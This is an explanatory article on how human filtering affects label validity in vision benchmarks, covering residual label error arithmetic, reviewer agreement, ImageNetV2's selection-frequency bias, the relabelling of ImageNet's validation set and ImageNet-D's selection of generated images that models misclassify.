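# Human filtering of generated test images and the validity of their labels in vision benchmarks

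## How a generated test image gets its label

A vision benchmark is a set of images, each with a question and a correct answer, that researchers use to compare AI models. In many recent benchmarks, the images come from an image generator, a model that draws or edits pictures on request, because they show scenes that are rare or do not exist, such as a dog with five legs or the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. Most of these benchmarks test vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Generators often fail to produce what the benchmark's makers want, so people look through the results and keep the images that seem right.

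To make a picture of a five-legged dog, a researcher starts with an ordinary side view of a dog and asks an image editor to add a leg. For the leg-counting images they made for *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini for an exact number of legs, each matching the original legs in size and texture, against an unchanged background. An edited image may have the five legs requested, but it may also have four or six, or a fifth that merges into the belly, so the researcher tries more than once. For the animals with an extra leg in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made four separate attempts per animal, inspected the results by hand, discarded the failures and kept one good picture of each. The dog then went into the released set with the correct answer "5". That answer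 comes from a rule, five for every mammal and three for every bird, so only the inspection confirms that it matches the picture.

The makers of a generated image first choose a property it should have (five legs) and derive the label from that ("5"). Only then does someone check whether the picture has the property. With a photograph, at least in the simplest case, an annotator looks at the finished picture and labels what it shows. Lassoued, Loesch and Audigier (2026) make a similar point in *ABACUS* about edits that add or remove objects, where the number in the prompt describes the instruction rather than the image. They asked people to count the objects in 600 edited pictures and found that the count rarely matched the request. They therefore graded automatic counters against the human count instead of the prompt.

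Synthetic test images were in use before the validity of their labels became a problem. According to *Scaffolding Coordinates to Promote Vision-Language Coordination in Large Multi-Modal Models* (2024), a program renders the images in CLEVR, a 2017 test set of cubes, spheres and similar objects, and the annotations are correct by construction. This changed with sets like WHOOPS!, which Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues introduced in *Breaking Common Sense* (2023). They recruited 30 designers to make 500 images that defy common sense, such as Einstein with a smartphone. Each image took around 25 rounds of revision and had to convince a small control group. Later benchmark makers generated images in bulk and discarded those that failed.

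### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

In human filtering, people inspect candidate images and keep only those they accept. If the images are supposed to show a dog with five legs, a reviewer can mistakenly keep one that shows four, which is a false acceptance, or discard a valid image that shows five.

A false acceptance adds an image with a wrong label to the released set. The share of released images with wrong labels is the residual label error. A false rejection doesn't affect the labels of the remaining images, and if the reviewer rejects good images at random, it only makes the set smaller. But if the reviewer tends to reject dark-furred dogs, for example, because their legs are hard to tell apart, the released set will differ systematically from the images it was meant to represent. This selection bias can be large even when every released label is correct.

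Wrong labels here bias the results rather than adding neutral noise. The five-legged dog is a counterfactual image, meaning a familiar thing with one feature changed so that the usual answer is wrong. If the editor left the dog with four legs and the reviewer missed it, a model that correctly counts the legs and answers "4" is marked wrong. That result looks the same as the failure the benchmark is meant to detect, in which a model answers from prior knowledge of dogs instead of from the image.

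A label is not always clearly right or wrong. *CNS-Bench* (2025) adds snow or a cartoon style to generated pictures of ordinary objects, which made it necessary to check label preservation, that is, whether an altered image still belongs to the class on its label. Annotators could choose "partly class" for pictures that show some features of the class but lack important ones. The arithmetic that follows treats every label as either right or wrong.

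### How many wrong labels survive

Let *g* be the share of candidates in which the generator succeeded, *a* the probability that the reviewer accepts a good image, and *b* the probability that the reviewer accepts a bad one. Of all candidates, a fraction *ga* is good and gets through, and a fraction (1 − *g*)*b* is bad and gets through. The released set contains both, so

$$\text{residual label error} = \frac{(1-g)\,b}{g\,a + (1-g)\,b}$$

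A fairly careful reviewer might keep 90% of the images that match their labels (*a* = 0.9) and 5% of those that don't (*b* = 0.05). If the generator succeeds nine times in ten, the share of kept images with wrong labels is 0.005 / 0.815, or 0.6%. If it succeeds one time in four, there are three bad images for every good one, and with the same reviewer the share rises to 0.0375 / 0.2625, or 14.3%. A model that read every picture correctly would then score about 86%.

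The odds that a candidate image is bad rather than good are (1 − *g*)/*g*. The reviewer's filtering multiplies these odds by *b*/*a*, which is 1/18 here, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 162, and odds of 3 to 1 become 1 to 6.

To fill in the formula for a real set, someone has to recheck the rejected images as well as the accepted ones. *VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for one run of its pipeline, although its filter is a model (Gemini-3-Pro) and its images are used for training, not testing. A manual audit of all 140 candidates found 109 correct. The filter had accepted 99 of those and 1 of the 31 wrong ones, which gives *g* = 0.78, *a* = 0.91, *b* = 0.03 and a residual label error of 1 in 100. With a generator that succeeds one time in four, the same filter would leave a label error of 9.6%. The estimate of *b* is based on a single accepted image, and its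 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%, so even the 1% label error is uncertain.

*g* depends heavily on the property being changed. Wang and colleagues' annotators accepted 90.2% of the candidates with a changed traffic-sign shape and 88.9% of those with a changed animal colour, but only 36.4% (110 of 302) of those with a changed number of legs. These acceptance rates are not values of *g*, because the annotators also rejected ambiguous and poor-quality images, which may account for part of the gap. But other evidence also suggests that *g* is low for changes in count. Lassoued and colleagues found that leading editors, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT-Image-1, missed the requested count on most edits. In an experiment in *Banana100* (2026), Google's Nano Banana Pro was instructed to add one apple to a table at each step. It failed when there were only about seven apples,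 and in the next step it added a whole row.

So the properties that are hardest to generate are also the hardest to label reliably. A low *g* raises the error even when reviewers are just as good at catching bad images. They may also miss a larger share of them, because a half-formed fifth leg is probably easier to overlook than a flamingo that stayed pink.

### A second pair of eyes

Adding a second reviewer can reduce the error. If both must accept an image and their errors are independent, *a* becomes 0.81 and *b* becomes 0.0025. For the generator that succeeds one time in four, the error drops from 14.3% to 0.9%, but the share of good images rejected rises from 10% to 19%. A majority vote among three reviewers keeps more of the good images than requiring two reviewers to agree, but accepts slightly more of the bad ones.

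| Rule (each reviewer has *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.05) | Good images kept | Error at *g* = 0.9 | Error at *g* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 0.6% | 14.3% |
| Two of three accept, independent errors | 97% | 0.08% | 2.2% |
| Both of two accept, independent errors | 81% | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| Both of two accept, and the second passes half of the bad images that the first passed | 81% | 0.3% | 8.5% |

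The second reviewer reduces the error to 0.9% only if the two reviewers' errors are independent. If they share half of their false acceptances, the error falls only to 8.5%. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) states that independence requires human coders' errors to come from slips or inattention, not from a bias tied to the content they are judging.

Errors in labelling generated images often come from what the image shows. For example, if a dog's tail hangs down between its hind legs, two reviewers who know that the dog should have five legs may both look for the fifth and mistake the tail for it. A confirmatory question, which names the intended label and asks the reviewer to agree, encourages this mistake. Blind labelling removes this shared cause of error because annotators don't know the intended label or whether anyone edited the image, but they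 may still mistake the tail for a leg.

The effect is easier to measure in models than in people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge the same items and found that the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *JABER* (2026) links this kind of dependence to common model families, training data, prompts and evaluation criteria. Human reviewers are less alike than such models, but colleagues in one laboratory who follow the same instruction sheet still share criteria, so 0.9% is a best case for them.

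### What agreement measures

Researchers usually report inter-annotator agreement as evidence that their labels are sound. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of images on which two annotators give the same answer. Some of this agreement can be due to chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* points out that two people who toss fair coins to decide between "accept" and "reject" agree half the time. The usual statistic that corrects for chance is kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

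For example, the two annotators in Zhou and colleagues' audit were the human auditor and the model filter, which gave the same verdict on 129 of 140 images, or 92.1%. The auditor judged 78% of the images correct and the filter accepted 71%. Two annotators giving verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 62% of the time, so kappa is (0.921 − 0.619) / (1 − 0.619), or 0.79.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement depends on how common each answer is. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* notes this dependence when it gives the rule of thumb that a kappa of 0.6 or more is substantial. If two reviewers each accept 95% of images, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance alone, so an actual agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. Partly for such reasons, statisticians have proposed other estimates of chance agreement, including Gwet's,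 which *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* examines.

Agreement between annotators does not measure whether a label is correct. When three annotators sorted WHOOPS! images and ordinary counterparts into "weird" and "normal", they were unanimous in only 70% of cases, yet their majority vote matched the designers' intention 92% of the time. Two reviewers can also agree perfectly and be wrong, for example if both count an animal's tail as a leg.

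### Right labels, wrong mix

Selection bias can arise without anyone making a mistake, as *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows. The benchmark tests whether VLMs answer from habit instead of from the image. A language model wrote counterfactual situations in eleven areas of common knowledge, and three graduate students vetted the texts. The image generator DALL-E 3 then made twelve pictures for each of the 421 remaining situations, 5,052 in all. Three graduate students saw the intended true and false statements while judging each picture, and a picture needed at least two acceptances to be kept. This left 2,274 pictures, or 45%.

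Among the situations with at least one picture left after human filtering, those about diet (a moose eating macaroni and cheese) retained 459 of 516 pictures, or 89%, while those about weight (a gummy bear outweighing a filing cabinet) retained 113 of 432, or 26%. The rates differ because a picture about diet only needs to put two things in one frame, such as a moose and a bowl of macaroni, while relative weight has to show in something like the tilt of a seesaw.

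Suppose that all 2,274 labels are right. The mix still moves the scores, because models do not find the areas equally hard. OmniLMM, an open VLM, scored 99.0% on diet and 0% on weight in the main test. Averaging its eleven area scores equally gives 71.8%; weighting them by the number of surviving pictures gives 77.1%. Those five points come from what the reviewers let through, first as text and then as pictures. (The published total, 81.4%, is higher again because it leaves out items on which the model had already failed a preliminary check.)

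The images that pass the filter are also unlikely to be typical of their area. The pictures about weight that got two acceptances are presumably the ones in which the seesaw clearly tilts, and these may be easier for a model than the ones the students discarded. Filtering can also deliberately make a test set harder. ImageNet-D, for example, kept generated images because models got them wrong.

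## ImageNet: what selecting photographs by human vote did to a test set

Researchers have studied human filtering more closely in ImageNet than in any other vision benchmark. ImageNet consists of web photographs, not generated images, but its labeling followed a similar order. A search query supplied the label, then people checked whether the picture matched it.

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and throne, and researchers usually report scores on its 50,000 validation images. ImageNet's makers searched the web for each class name and showed the results in grids to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers read a definition of the class and ticked every image that contained such an object, regardless of what else was in the picture. An image went into the set if a large enough majority ticked it, and the threshold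 varied by class.

### Selection frequency

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated this process in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to find out whether models that did well on the old images would do as well on new ones. They downloaded 208,145 candidate images from Flickr and had at least ten workers judge each one. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who say it contains the named class. The researchers mixed old validation images into the grids so that the same workers judged both sets. The old images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

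This average hides large differences between classes. Pictures of African elephants mostly scored between 0.8 and 1.0, while pictures of metal nails scored much lower because workers confused them with fingernails. Recht and colleagues therefore matched the new set to the old one class by class. They sorted the old images of each class into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images per class in the same proportions. These 10,000 images are now known as ImageNetV2. They also built two other sets from the same candidates, using simpler rules.

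| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old images' selection frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from the same source and the same workers, and the researchers checked each one and removed images they considered wrong. For ImageNetV2 this took 33 rounds of removing and replacing images. The choice of selection rule alone still moved the average score by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet (2012) and a few models of similar accuracy. The models ranked in nearly the same order on ImageNetV2 as on the old set.

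The drop on ImageNetV2 was harder to explain, because models lost almost 12 points on images that were, by the workers' votes, at least as easy to recognise as the old ones (0.73 against 0.71).

### Why ten votes can mislead

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of this drop to noise in the votes. Ten votes only estimate an image's true rate, which is the share of all such workers who would tick it. Some images get more votes than their true rate warrants, and a filter that keeps images with many votes tends to select them.

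A simple threshold shows the effect. Suppose that three quarters of the candidates for a class have a true rate of 0.6 and one quarter have a true rate of 0.8. Ten workers vote on each candidate, and the benchmark's makers keep those with at least eight votes. A candidate of the weaker kind passes 16.7% of the time and one of the stronger kind 67.8% of the time. The share of weaker images among those kept is

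$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.1673}{0.75 \times 0.1673 + 0.25 \times 0.6778} \approx 0.425$$

or about 43%. This is the formula for residual label error with *g* = 0.25, except that the weaker images need not have wrong labels. They may only be harder to recognise. If a model classifies 90% of the stronger images correctly and 70% of the weaker ones, it scores about 81% on the kept set, although the makers set the threshold at eight votes to get images like the stronger ones.

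The problem can't be detected from the votes that selected the images. The kept images received 8.5 votes out of ten on average, but ten new workers would give them only about 7.1. Collecting more votes per image would greatly reduce the problem. With forty workers and a threshold of thirty-two votes, only 3% of the kept images would be of the weaker kind.

ImageNetV2 used matching rather than a single threshold, but matching has the same weakness when the two pools differ. The old images had already passed one round of filtering, so most of them probably had high true rates, while the Flickr candidates were unfiltered. Suppose three quarters of the old images are of the stronger kind but only one quarter of the candidates are. Among images with exactly eight votes, 88% of the old ones are then of the stronger kind, compared with 45% of the candidates. Pairing an old image with a candidate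 that has the same number of votes therefore replaces, on average, an easier image with a harder one.

Engstrom and colleagues worked this out for a continuous range of true rates. In their simplest model, the candidates' true rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters *α* and *β*, and the old images' true rates follow one with parameters *α* + 1 and *β*. If *n* workers vote on each image, the matched set has the distribution

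$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{old}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{candidates}}$$

With *α* = *β* = 2 and ten workers, 71% of the matched set is distributed like the old images and 29% like the unfiltered candidates. With forty workers, the share distributed like the unfiltered candidates falls to 9%, but no finite number of workers reduces it to zero.

### How much of the drop was noise

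To test this explanation, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image, for all of ImageNetV2 and part of the original set. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%, so ImageNetV2 trailed by 4.5 points, whereas it had appeared to lead by two in the first study. Both averages were higher than before, probably because the new study paid more and admitted only workers with good records. But the workers didn't know which set an image came from, so these changes should have affected both sets about equally.

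The original votes provided similar evidence. When the researchers used five votes per image to build a matched set and kept the other votes for checking, the new set averaged 0.71 on the votes used to select it and 0.69 on the others. Matching with five votes instead of ten also increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise were responsible.

They then estimated how far accuracy would have dropped if the true rates had matched. The original drop, averaged over their models, was 11.7 ± 1.0 points. Reweighting ImageNetV2 with the 40 new votes per image reduced it to 5.7 points. Rates estimated from 40 votes are still noisy, so they corrected for this in two ways. The jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one annotator at a time, gave 4.6 points. Fitting smooth curves to the true rates gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points, which is their main estimate. By that estimate,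 biased selection accounts for about 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

The direction of the bias is well supported, since it appears in both the old and the new votes, but its size is less certain. Most of the correction comes directly from the new votes, but the last two points depend on the fitted curves, and the original data had too few votes per image for an independent estimate. Engstrom and colleagues also left out two effects that could shrink the unexplained part further. First, some workers tick more images than others regardless of what the images show, which adds noise. Second, two groups of workers, several years apart, had approved the old images, while only the second group had approved the new ones.

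Recht and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The two analyses agree on a good deal, because Recht and colleagues had already attributed the drop to small variations in human annotation and concluded that the new images were slightly harder. However, they took the drop as a sign that models generalise poorly even to closely similar data, whereas the later analysis attributes much of it to a test set that was harder than intended. The correction also weakens the evidence that better models are more robust. In the first study, each point gained on the old set went with 1.1 points on the new one, but after correction the ratio was 1.01 ± 0.09, so the extra gain may not exist.

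Votes can also change how varied a class is. *LAIONet* is a counterpart to ImageNet made of images selected by their captions from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. According to *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023), images of the same class resemble each other more in ImageNet than in LAIONet, and models do worse on the classes that vary more. The paper suggests this is because ImageNet's annotators saw each picture before deciding, so their idea of a typical throne, for example, could influence which pictures of thrones they kept. The comparison is indirect because the two datasets also draw their images from different sources.

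### What a confirmatory question misses

The question ImageNet's makers asked caused another problem, which more votes would not have solved. Workers said whether a picture contained one given class, such as a Lhasa apso, but never had to say what the picture showed. They also didn't know that the other classes included similar dogs. Researchers have since asked people the same kind of question about generated images, for example in ImageNet-D.

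In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) compared this kind of question with a choice between labels. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and combined each image's ImageNet label with the top five predictions from each of ten models. This gave about 14 different labels per image. Workers first judged each label separately, answering the same confirmatory question that ImageNet's makers had used. A new group of workers then saw the labels that many had confirmed, usually fewer than five, side by side. They chose one label for each distinct object and identified the main object.

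When asked the confirmatory question, workers accepted many labels that could not all be right. For nearly 40% of the images, they confirmed another label at least as often as the ImageNet label, and for more than 70%, they confirmed another label at least half as often. Some of these images contain several objects, so two labels can both be correct. But workers often confirmed as many as ten labels even for images in which they saw only one object.

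When workers had to choose among labels, they settled on far fewer, partly because each worker could pick only one label per object. The label they chose for the main object matched ImageNet's on only about 80% of the images, even though ImageNet's label was among the options. Images with several objects again account for some of the mismatch. Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 had more than one object, and in 650 of those most workers considered the main object to be something other than what ImageNet had labeled.

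Workers could choose only among labels that models had proposed, and the confirmatory question had already removed the unpopular ones, so a correct label that no model suggested could never appear. The workers were also not experts, and some of the confusion was about classes that few people can tell apart, such as ImageNet's 24 breeds of terrier. The comparison therefore doesn't give an error rate for ImageNet, but it does show that a worker's "yes" is weak evidence for one label over a similar one. If the search engine returned an assault rifle for "rifle", most workers would probably have confirmed it, and the label would in practice have come from the search engine.

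The same problem arises with generated images when an incorrect image resembles the intended one, like the four-legged dog whose tail can be mistaken for a fifth leg. Some makers of counting benchmarks in 2026 avoided this with blind labelling.

### Relabelling all 50,000 images

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, which made it clearer how many wrong labels had survived the vote. Seven annotators trained by the researchers did the work at the Czech Technical University in Prague. They labelled the classes in 97 related groups so that they would have similar classes in mind at the same time. Before labelling a class, they looked through its images, consulted references such as the wildlife site iNaturalist and wrote down a definition. They then drew a box around each object that stood out on first viewing and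 gave it one or more of the 1,000 labels, or recorded that the image contained none of them. Software showed them suggestions from two models, which they could ignore.

By their count, about 12% of the original labels are wrong. The published totals divide these roughly 6,000 images into three groups:

- 2,763 images (5.5%) have one correct label, and it is not the original one.
- 1,387 images (2.8%) have several correct labels, none of them the original one.
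- 1,886 images (3.8%) contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

Another 15,279 images, or 31%, have a correct original label but also show objects from other classes. Some of the wrong labels are obvious, like "pier" for a suspension bridge. Others took research to identify. A snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" turned out to be a sidewinder, a similar-looking American species, after a reverse image search led to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

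An earlier study by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave a slightly higher figure for images without any correct class. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 images from 625 classes, leaving out most of the animals that are hard to identify. They found no correct class for 1,345 of the images, which is 4.3%, though they report it as approximately 5%. A model can score a point on these images only by guessing the incorrect label that ImageNet assigned.

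The 12% itself depends on human judgement. It could be too low, because the annotators worked class by class, so they knew the original label and may have been inclined to keep it. The researchers also preferred to rename or redefine a class that didn't fit its pictures rather than discard the pictures. For instance, the class "ear", which was supposed to mean spikes of grain, mostly contains corn. Both practices keep labels that a stricter reading would reject. The figure could also be too high, because the annotators were not specialists and the model suggestions may have led them to replace some correct labels.

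Kisel and colleagues checked their first round of labels by re-examining the images on which they had overruled ImageNet. Annotators saw the old label, the team's new label and the answers of two models, without knowing the source of each. In about half of the cases where OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with the new label, they adopted its answer or added it to theirs. Trained annotators had thus made many mistakes on the hardest images, although GPT-4o's answer was wrong, or at least failed to convince them, in the other half of these cases.

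How many labels annotators find also depends on how carefully they look. Volkov and colleagues found multiple valid labels for 33.3% of the images, compared with 21.6% for Tsipras and colleagues and between 11% and 18.3% in three other studies. Volkov's team first asked annotators to label every visible object, but dropped that rule because annotators were zooming in on objects a few dozen pixels wide.

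### What the new labels did to the scores

The new labels helped some models much more than others, according to figures from Volkov and colleagues, who left out the images without a correct class.

| Model | Accuracy with old labels | Accuracy with new labels | Accuracy where the only correct label is not the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
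| EfficientNet-L2 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 89.8% | 90.5% | 36.3% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (matches images with text) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (general-purpose VLM) | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL (general-purpose VLM) | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |

EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 18.8 to 13.7 points. In the last column, which covers images with a single correct label that differs from the old one, the general-purpose models beat the two trained on ImageNet's labels, although they were well behind elsewhere. This suggests that the lead shrank because models trained on ImageNet had learned some of its labelling habits, including mistaken ones, which raised their scores on the old test set.

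Only part of the gain comes from correcting wrong labels. The new scoring rule also accepts any valid label, so a model gets credit for naming the keyboard in a picture labelled "mouse". GPT-5.4's gain of 5.1 points is about 2,450 images. The model answered correctly on only about 1,830 images whose old label was wrong, so at least a quarter of the gain must come from images whose old label was right but incomplete.

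Scores also depend on how a study treats images that have no correct class. Kisel and colleagues counted any answer on these images as correct, which can raise a model's score by up to 4.3 points. Their reported gains of 6.0 points for GPT-4o and 10.8 for PaliGemma 2, a smaller open model, are not directly comparable with the later ones. EVA-02 lost 0.1 points in that study despite the generous rule.

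### Errors in benchmarks that build on ImageNet

ImageNet's errors carry over to other benchmarks in two ways. Some benchmarks reuse its images. ImageNet-C, for example, adds blur, noise and other damage to the validation images but keeps their labels, so a bridge mislabeled as a pier is still mislabeled. Other benchmarks, like ImageNetV2, collect new images for the same classes. This avoids the individual mistakes but keeps the overlapping classes and misleading names that caused many of them.

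Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels in six benchmarks of the second kind without relabelling them. They used only images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. On ImageNet, for the classes that also occur in ImageNetV2, this shared answer conflicted with the new labels 4.7% of the time, while on ImageNetV2 it conflicted with the benchmark's own labels 11.2% of the time. If the two models are equally reliable on both sets, the difference must come from the labels. The models agreed on 6,801 ImageNetV2 images, so the difference amounts to 436 wrong labels, or 4.4% of the whole set, even though its makers had checked every image themselves. The same method gave 2,861 errors among the 50,889 images of ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and 456 among the 30,000 of ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions.

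These figures are not strict lower bounds, though the researchers call them that because the method can't detect errors on images where the two models disagree. The method may also count errors that aren't there. ImageNetV2 has one label per image, while the new ImageNet labels allow several, so a picture with two valid answers can count as an error in ImageNetV2 but not in ImageNet. The models may also be less reliable on the other benchmarks. This is a particular concern for ImageNet-A, where the estimate is 433 errors among 7,500 images, because its makers deliberately chose photographs that a classifier got wrong.

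## ImageNet-D: keeping the generated images that models get wrong

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, applied the idea behind ImageNet-A to generated images. They made a large pool of images, kept those that four models all misclassified, and only then asked people whether the labels were right. The reviewers therefore saw only images on which the models and the label disagreed. (An unrelated test set has the same name: Rusak et al. (2022), in *ImageNet-D*, tested classifiers on paintings, clip art, sketches and other styles.)

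### From prompt to test set

Zhang and colleagues started from the 113 object classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects against chosen backgrounds. They paired each class with 547 variations (468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials), for a total of 61,811 pairs. They turned each pair into a short prompt, such as "a backpack in the wheat field", and generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available image generator. The intended label was the class in the prompt, so a picture generated from this example is mislabeled if it shows a suitcase instead of a backpack, but not if only the wheat field is missing.

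Most images in the pool were easy for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It correctly classified 95.8% of those with varied backgrounds, 94.0% of those with varied textures and 93.8% of those with varied materials, compared with 74.64% of ImageNet's photographs. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, had found a similar gap with Google's Imagen generator. A standard classifier, ResNet-50, badly misclassified 0.11% of Imagen's Persian cats but 16% of ImageNet's. They suggest that the generator's images are more typical of their class. Wrong labels in ImageNet probably widen the gap too.

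Zhang and colleagues wanted a hard test, so they discarded the images that models got right. They chose four surrogates to stand in for the models people would test later. Three were versions of CLIP (ViT-L/14, the same network at a higher resolution, and one built on ResNet-50), and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. They kept an image only if all four named the wrong class. One of the CLIP surrogates had classified the whole pool and got only about 4% to 6% of it wrong, so the selected images can't have made up more than that share.

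After the human check, 4,835 images remained: 3,764 with varied backgrounds, 498 with varied textures and 573 with varied materials. Materials account for 6% of the pairs but 12% of these images, and some classes contributed far more images than others. The mix of images in the benchmark therefore depends partly on what the surrogate models got wrong.

### Two questions and three sentinels

Graduate students checked the images first, but Zhang and colleagues don't report what question the students answered or how many images they rejected. Mechanical Turk workers checked the images next, and the supplement to *ImageNet-D* (2024) describes their task in detail. After practising on two examples, they answered two yes-or-no questions about each of up to 20 images per task. One was whether they could recognise the named object, with a warning that it might have a rare background, texture, material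 or style. The other was whether the object in the picture could be used as the named object. A yes to either question counted as accepting the label.

The question about use makes sense for objects made of strange materials, but it lets more objects count as members of a class. CLIP labeled one of the benchmark's spatulas a measuring cup and one of its ladles a mixing bowl. Someone could serve soup with a measuring cup, so a worker could honestly accept one as a "ladle". A model that answered "measuring cup" would lose a point for a correct answer. For both questions, workers also just confirm or reject a proposed label, and questions of this kind led workers to accept incompatible labels for ImageNet's photographs.

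To catch careless workers, Zhang and colleagues hid sentinels, or control images, in each task:

- A positive sentinel showed the named object clearly enough that several models classified it correctly. Workers had to say yes.
- A negative sentinel showed something else, such as a ladle when the named object was a chair. Workers had to say no.
- A consistency sentinel appeared twice, and workers had to give the same answer both times.

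Each task contained one positive, one negative and two consistency sentinels, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who failed any of them. A worker who says yes to everything fails the negative sentinel, the ladle, and a worker who clicks at random will rarely pass all the checks. But a lenient worker who would accept a stool as a chair passes easily, because they still reject the ladle, accept the obvious chair and give the same answers the second time.

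The negative sentinel therefore provides little evidence about false acceptance in difficult cases. One benchmark image labeled "plunger" has a badminton court as its background, and CLIP classified the object as a tennis racket. Reviewers have a hard time deciding whether an object like this is a slightly odd plunger or a failed one. A more useful sentinel would be a failed attempt at a plunger that looks like a racket.

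### What 91% agreement can mean

The supplement reports that 679 qualified workers completed 1,540 tasks, with ten workers per image and 91.09% agreement on sampled images. But 1,540 tasks of at most 20 images contain no more than 30,800 judgements, including those on sentinels, while ten judgements for each of the 4,835 images would require 48,350. The wording suggests that the qualified workers judged only a sample, in which case the labels of all the other images depend on the graduate students alone. Otherwise, the quality check left far fewer than ten usable judgements per image.

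The supplement doesn't define agreement, but it could be the share of judgements that confirmed the label. In that case, the label error implied by the 91.09% figure depends on how often workers accept valid and mislabelled images. If they accept 92% of valid images and 40% of mislabelled ones, about 2% of the images are mislabelled. If they accept 98% of valid images and still 40% of mislabelled ones, about 12% are.

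Agreement could also mean the share of worker pairs who gave the same answer. Workers who said yes 95.3% of the time, regardless of the picture, would reach 91.09% agreement by chance.

The figure makes it unlikely that a large part of the sample showed something unrelated to the label, like the ladle offered as a chair, because workers who had passed the sentinels would have rejected those images. But it doesn't measure how many near misses they accepted.

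### How selection concentrates wrong labels

If an image has the wrong label, a model that classifies it correctly is scored as wrong. Selecting the images that models get wrong therefore keeps nearly all of the mislabelled images but only a few of the valid ones.

Let *m* be the share of the pool with wrong labels, *s*₁ the probability that all the surrogates miss a mislabelled image, and *s*₂ the probability that they all miss a valid one. After selection,

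$$\text{mislabelled share} = \frac{m\,s_1}{m\,s_1 + (1-m)\,s_2}$$

This has the same form as the formula for residual label error, except that the surrogates replace the reviewer and select mislabelled images at a higher rate than valid ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the pool is mislabelled and that the surrogates jointly miss 90% of the mislabelled images and 3% of the valid ones. The mislabelled share of the selected images would then be 0.018 / 0.0474, or 38%.

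Human filtering therefore starts with a pool in which 38% of the images are bad. A reviewer who accepts 10% of the bad images and 95% of the good ones reduces that share to 6.1%. If the same reviewer had filtered the original pool, only 0.2% of the accepted images would have been bad. Other assumptions give different figures, but selecting images that models get wrong raises the error rate in every case here.

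| What all the surrogates miss (assumed) | Mislabelled before the human check | Mislabelled after it |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% of mislabelled images, 3% of valid ones | 25% | 3.5% |
| 90% of mislabelled images, 3% of valid ones | 38% | 6.1% |
| 90% of mislabelled images, 1% of valid ones | 65% | 16.2% |

The last row shows that stronger surrogates, or more of them, fail on fewer valid images but are still counted as failing when the label is wrong. Someone who rebuilt ImageNet-D today with better models would therefore need a stricter human check to reach the same label quality.

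The assumption of 2% is plausible. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 Imagen pictures, ten for each of 200 classes, and found that 3.95% did not show the right class. In 1.45%, the object came from a different family, such as a maraca in place of an ocarina. ImageNet-D used another generator and stranger prompts, so its rate could be higher. However, CLIP disagreed with only 4.2% of the labels in the background part of the pool. If CLIP disagrees with the label on 90% of mislabelled images, at most 4.7% of that part can be mislabelled.

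CLIP's accuracy also suggests that 3% is too high a joint miss rate for the valid images. With the inputs above, all four surrogates would miss 4.7% of the pool, but CLIP by itself missed only 4.2% on the backgrounds. If the total is lowered to 4.2% and the other two inputs stay the same, the mislabelled share rises from 38% to 43%.

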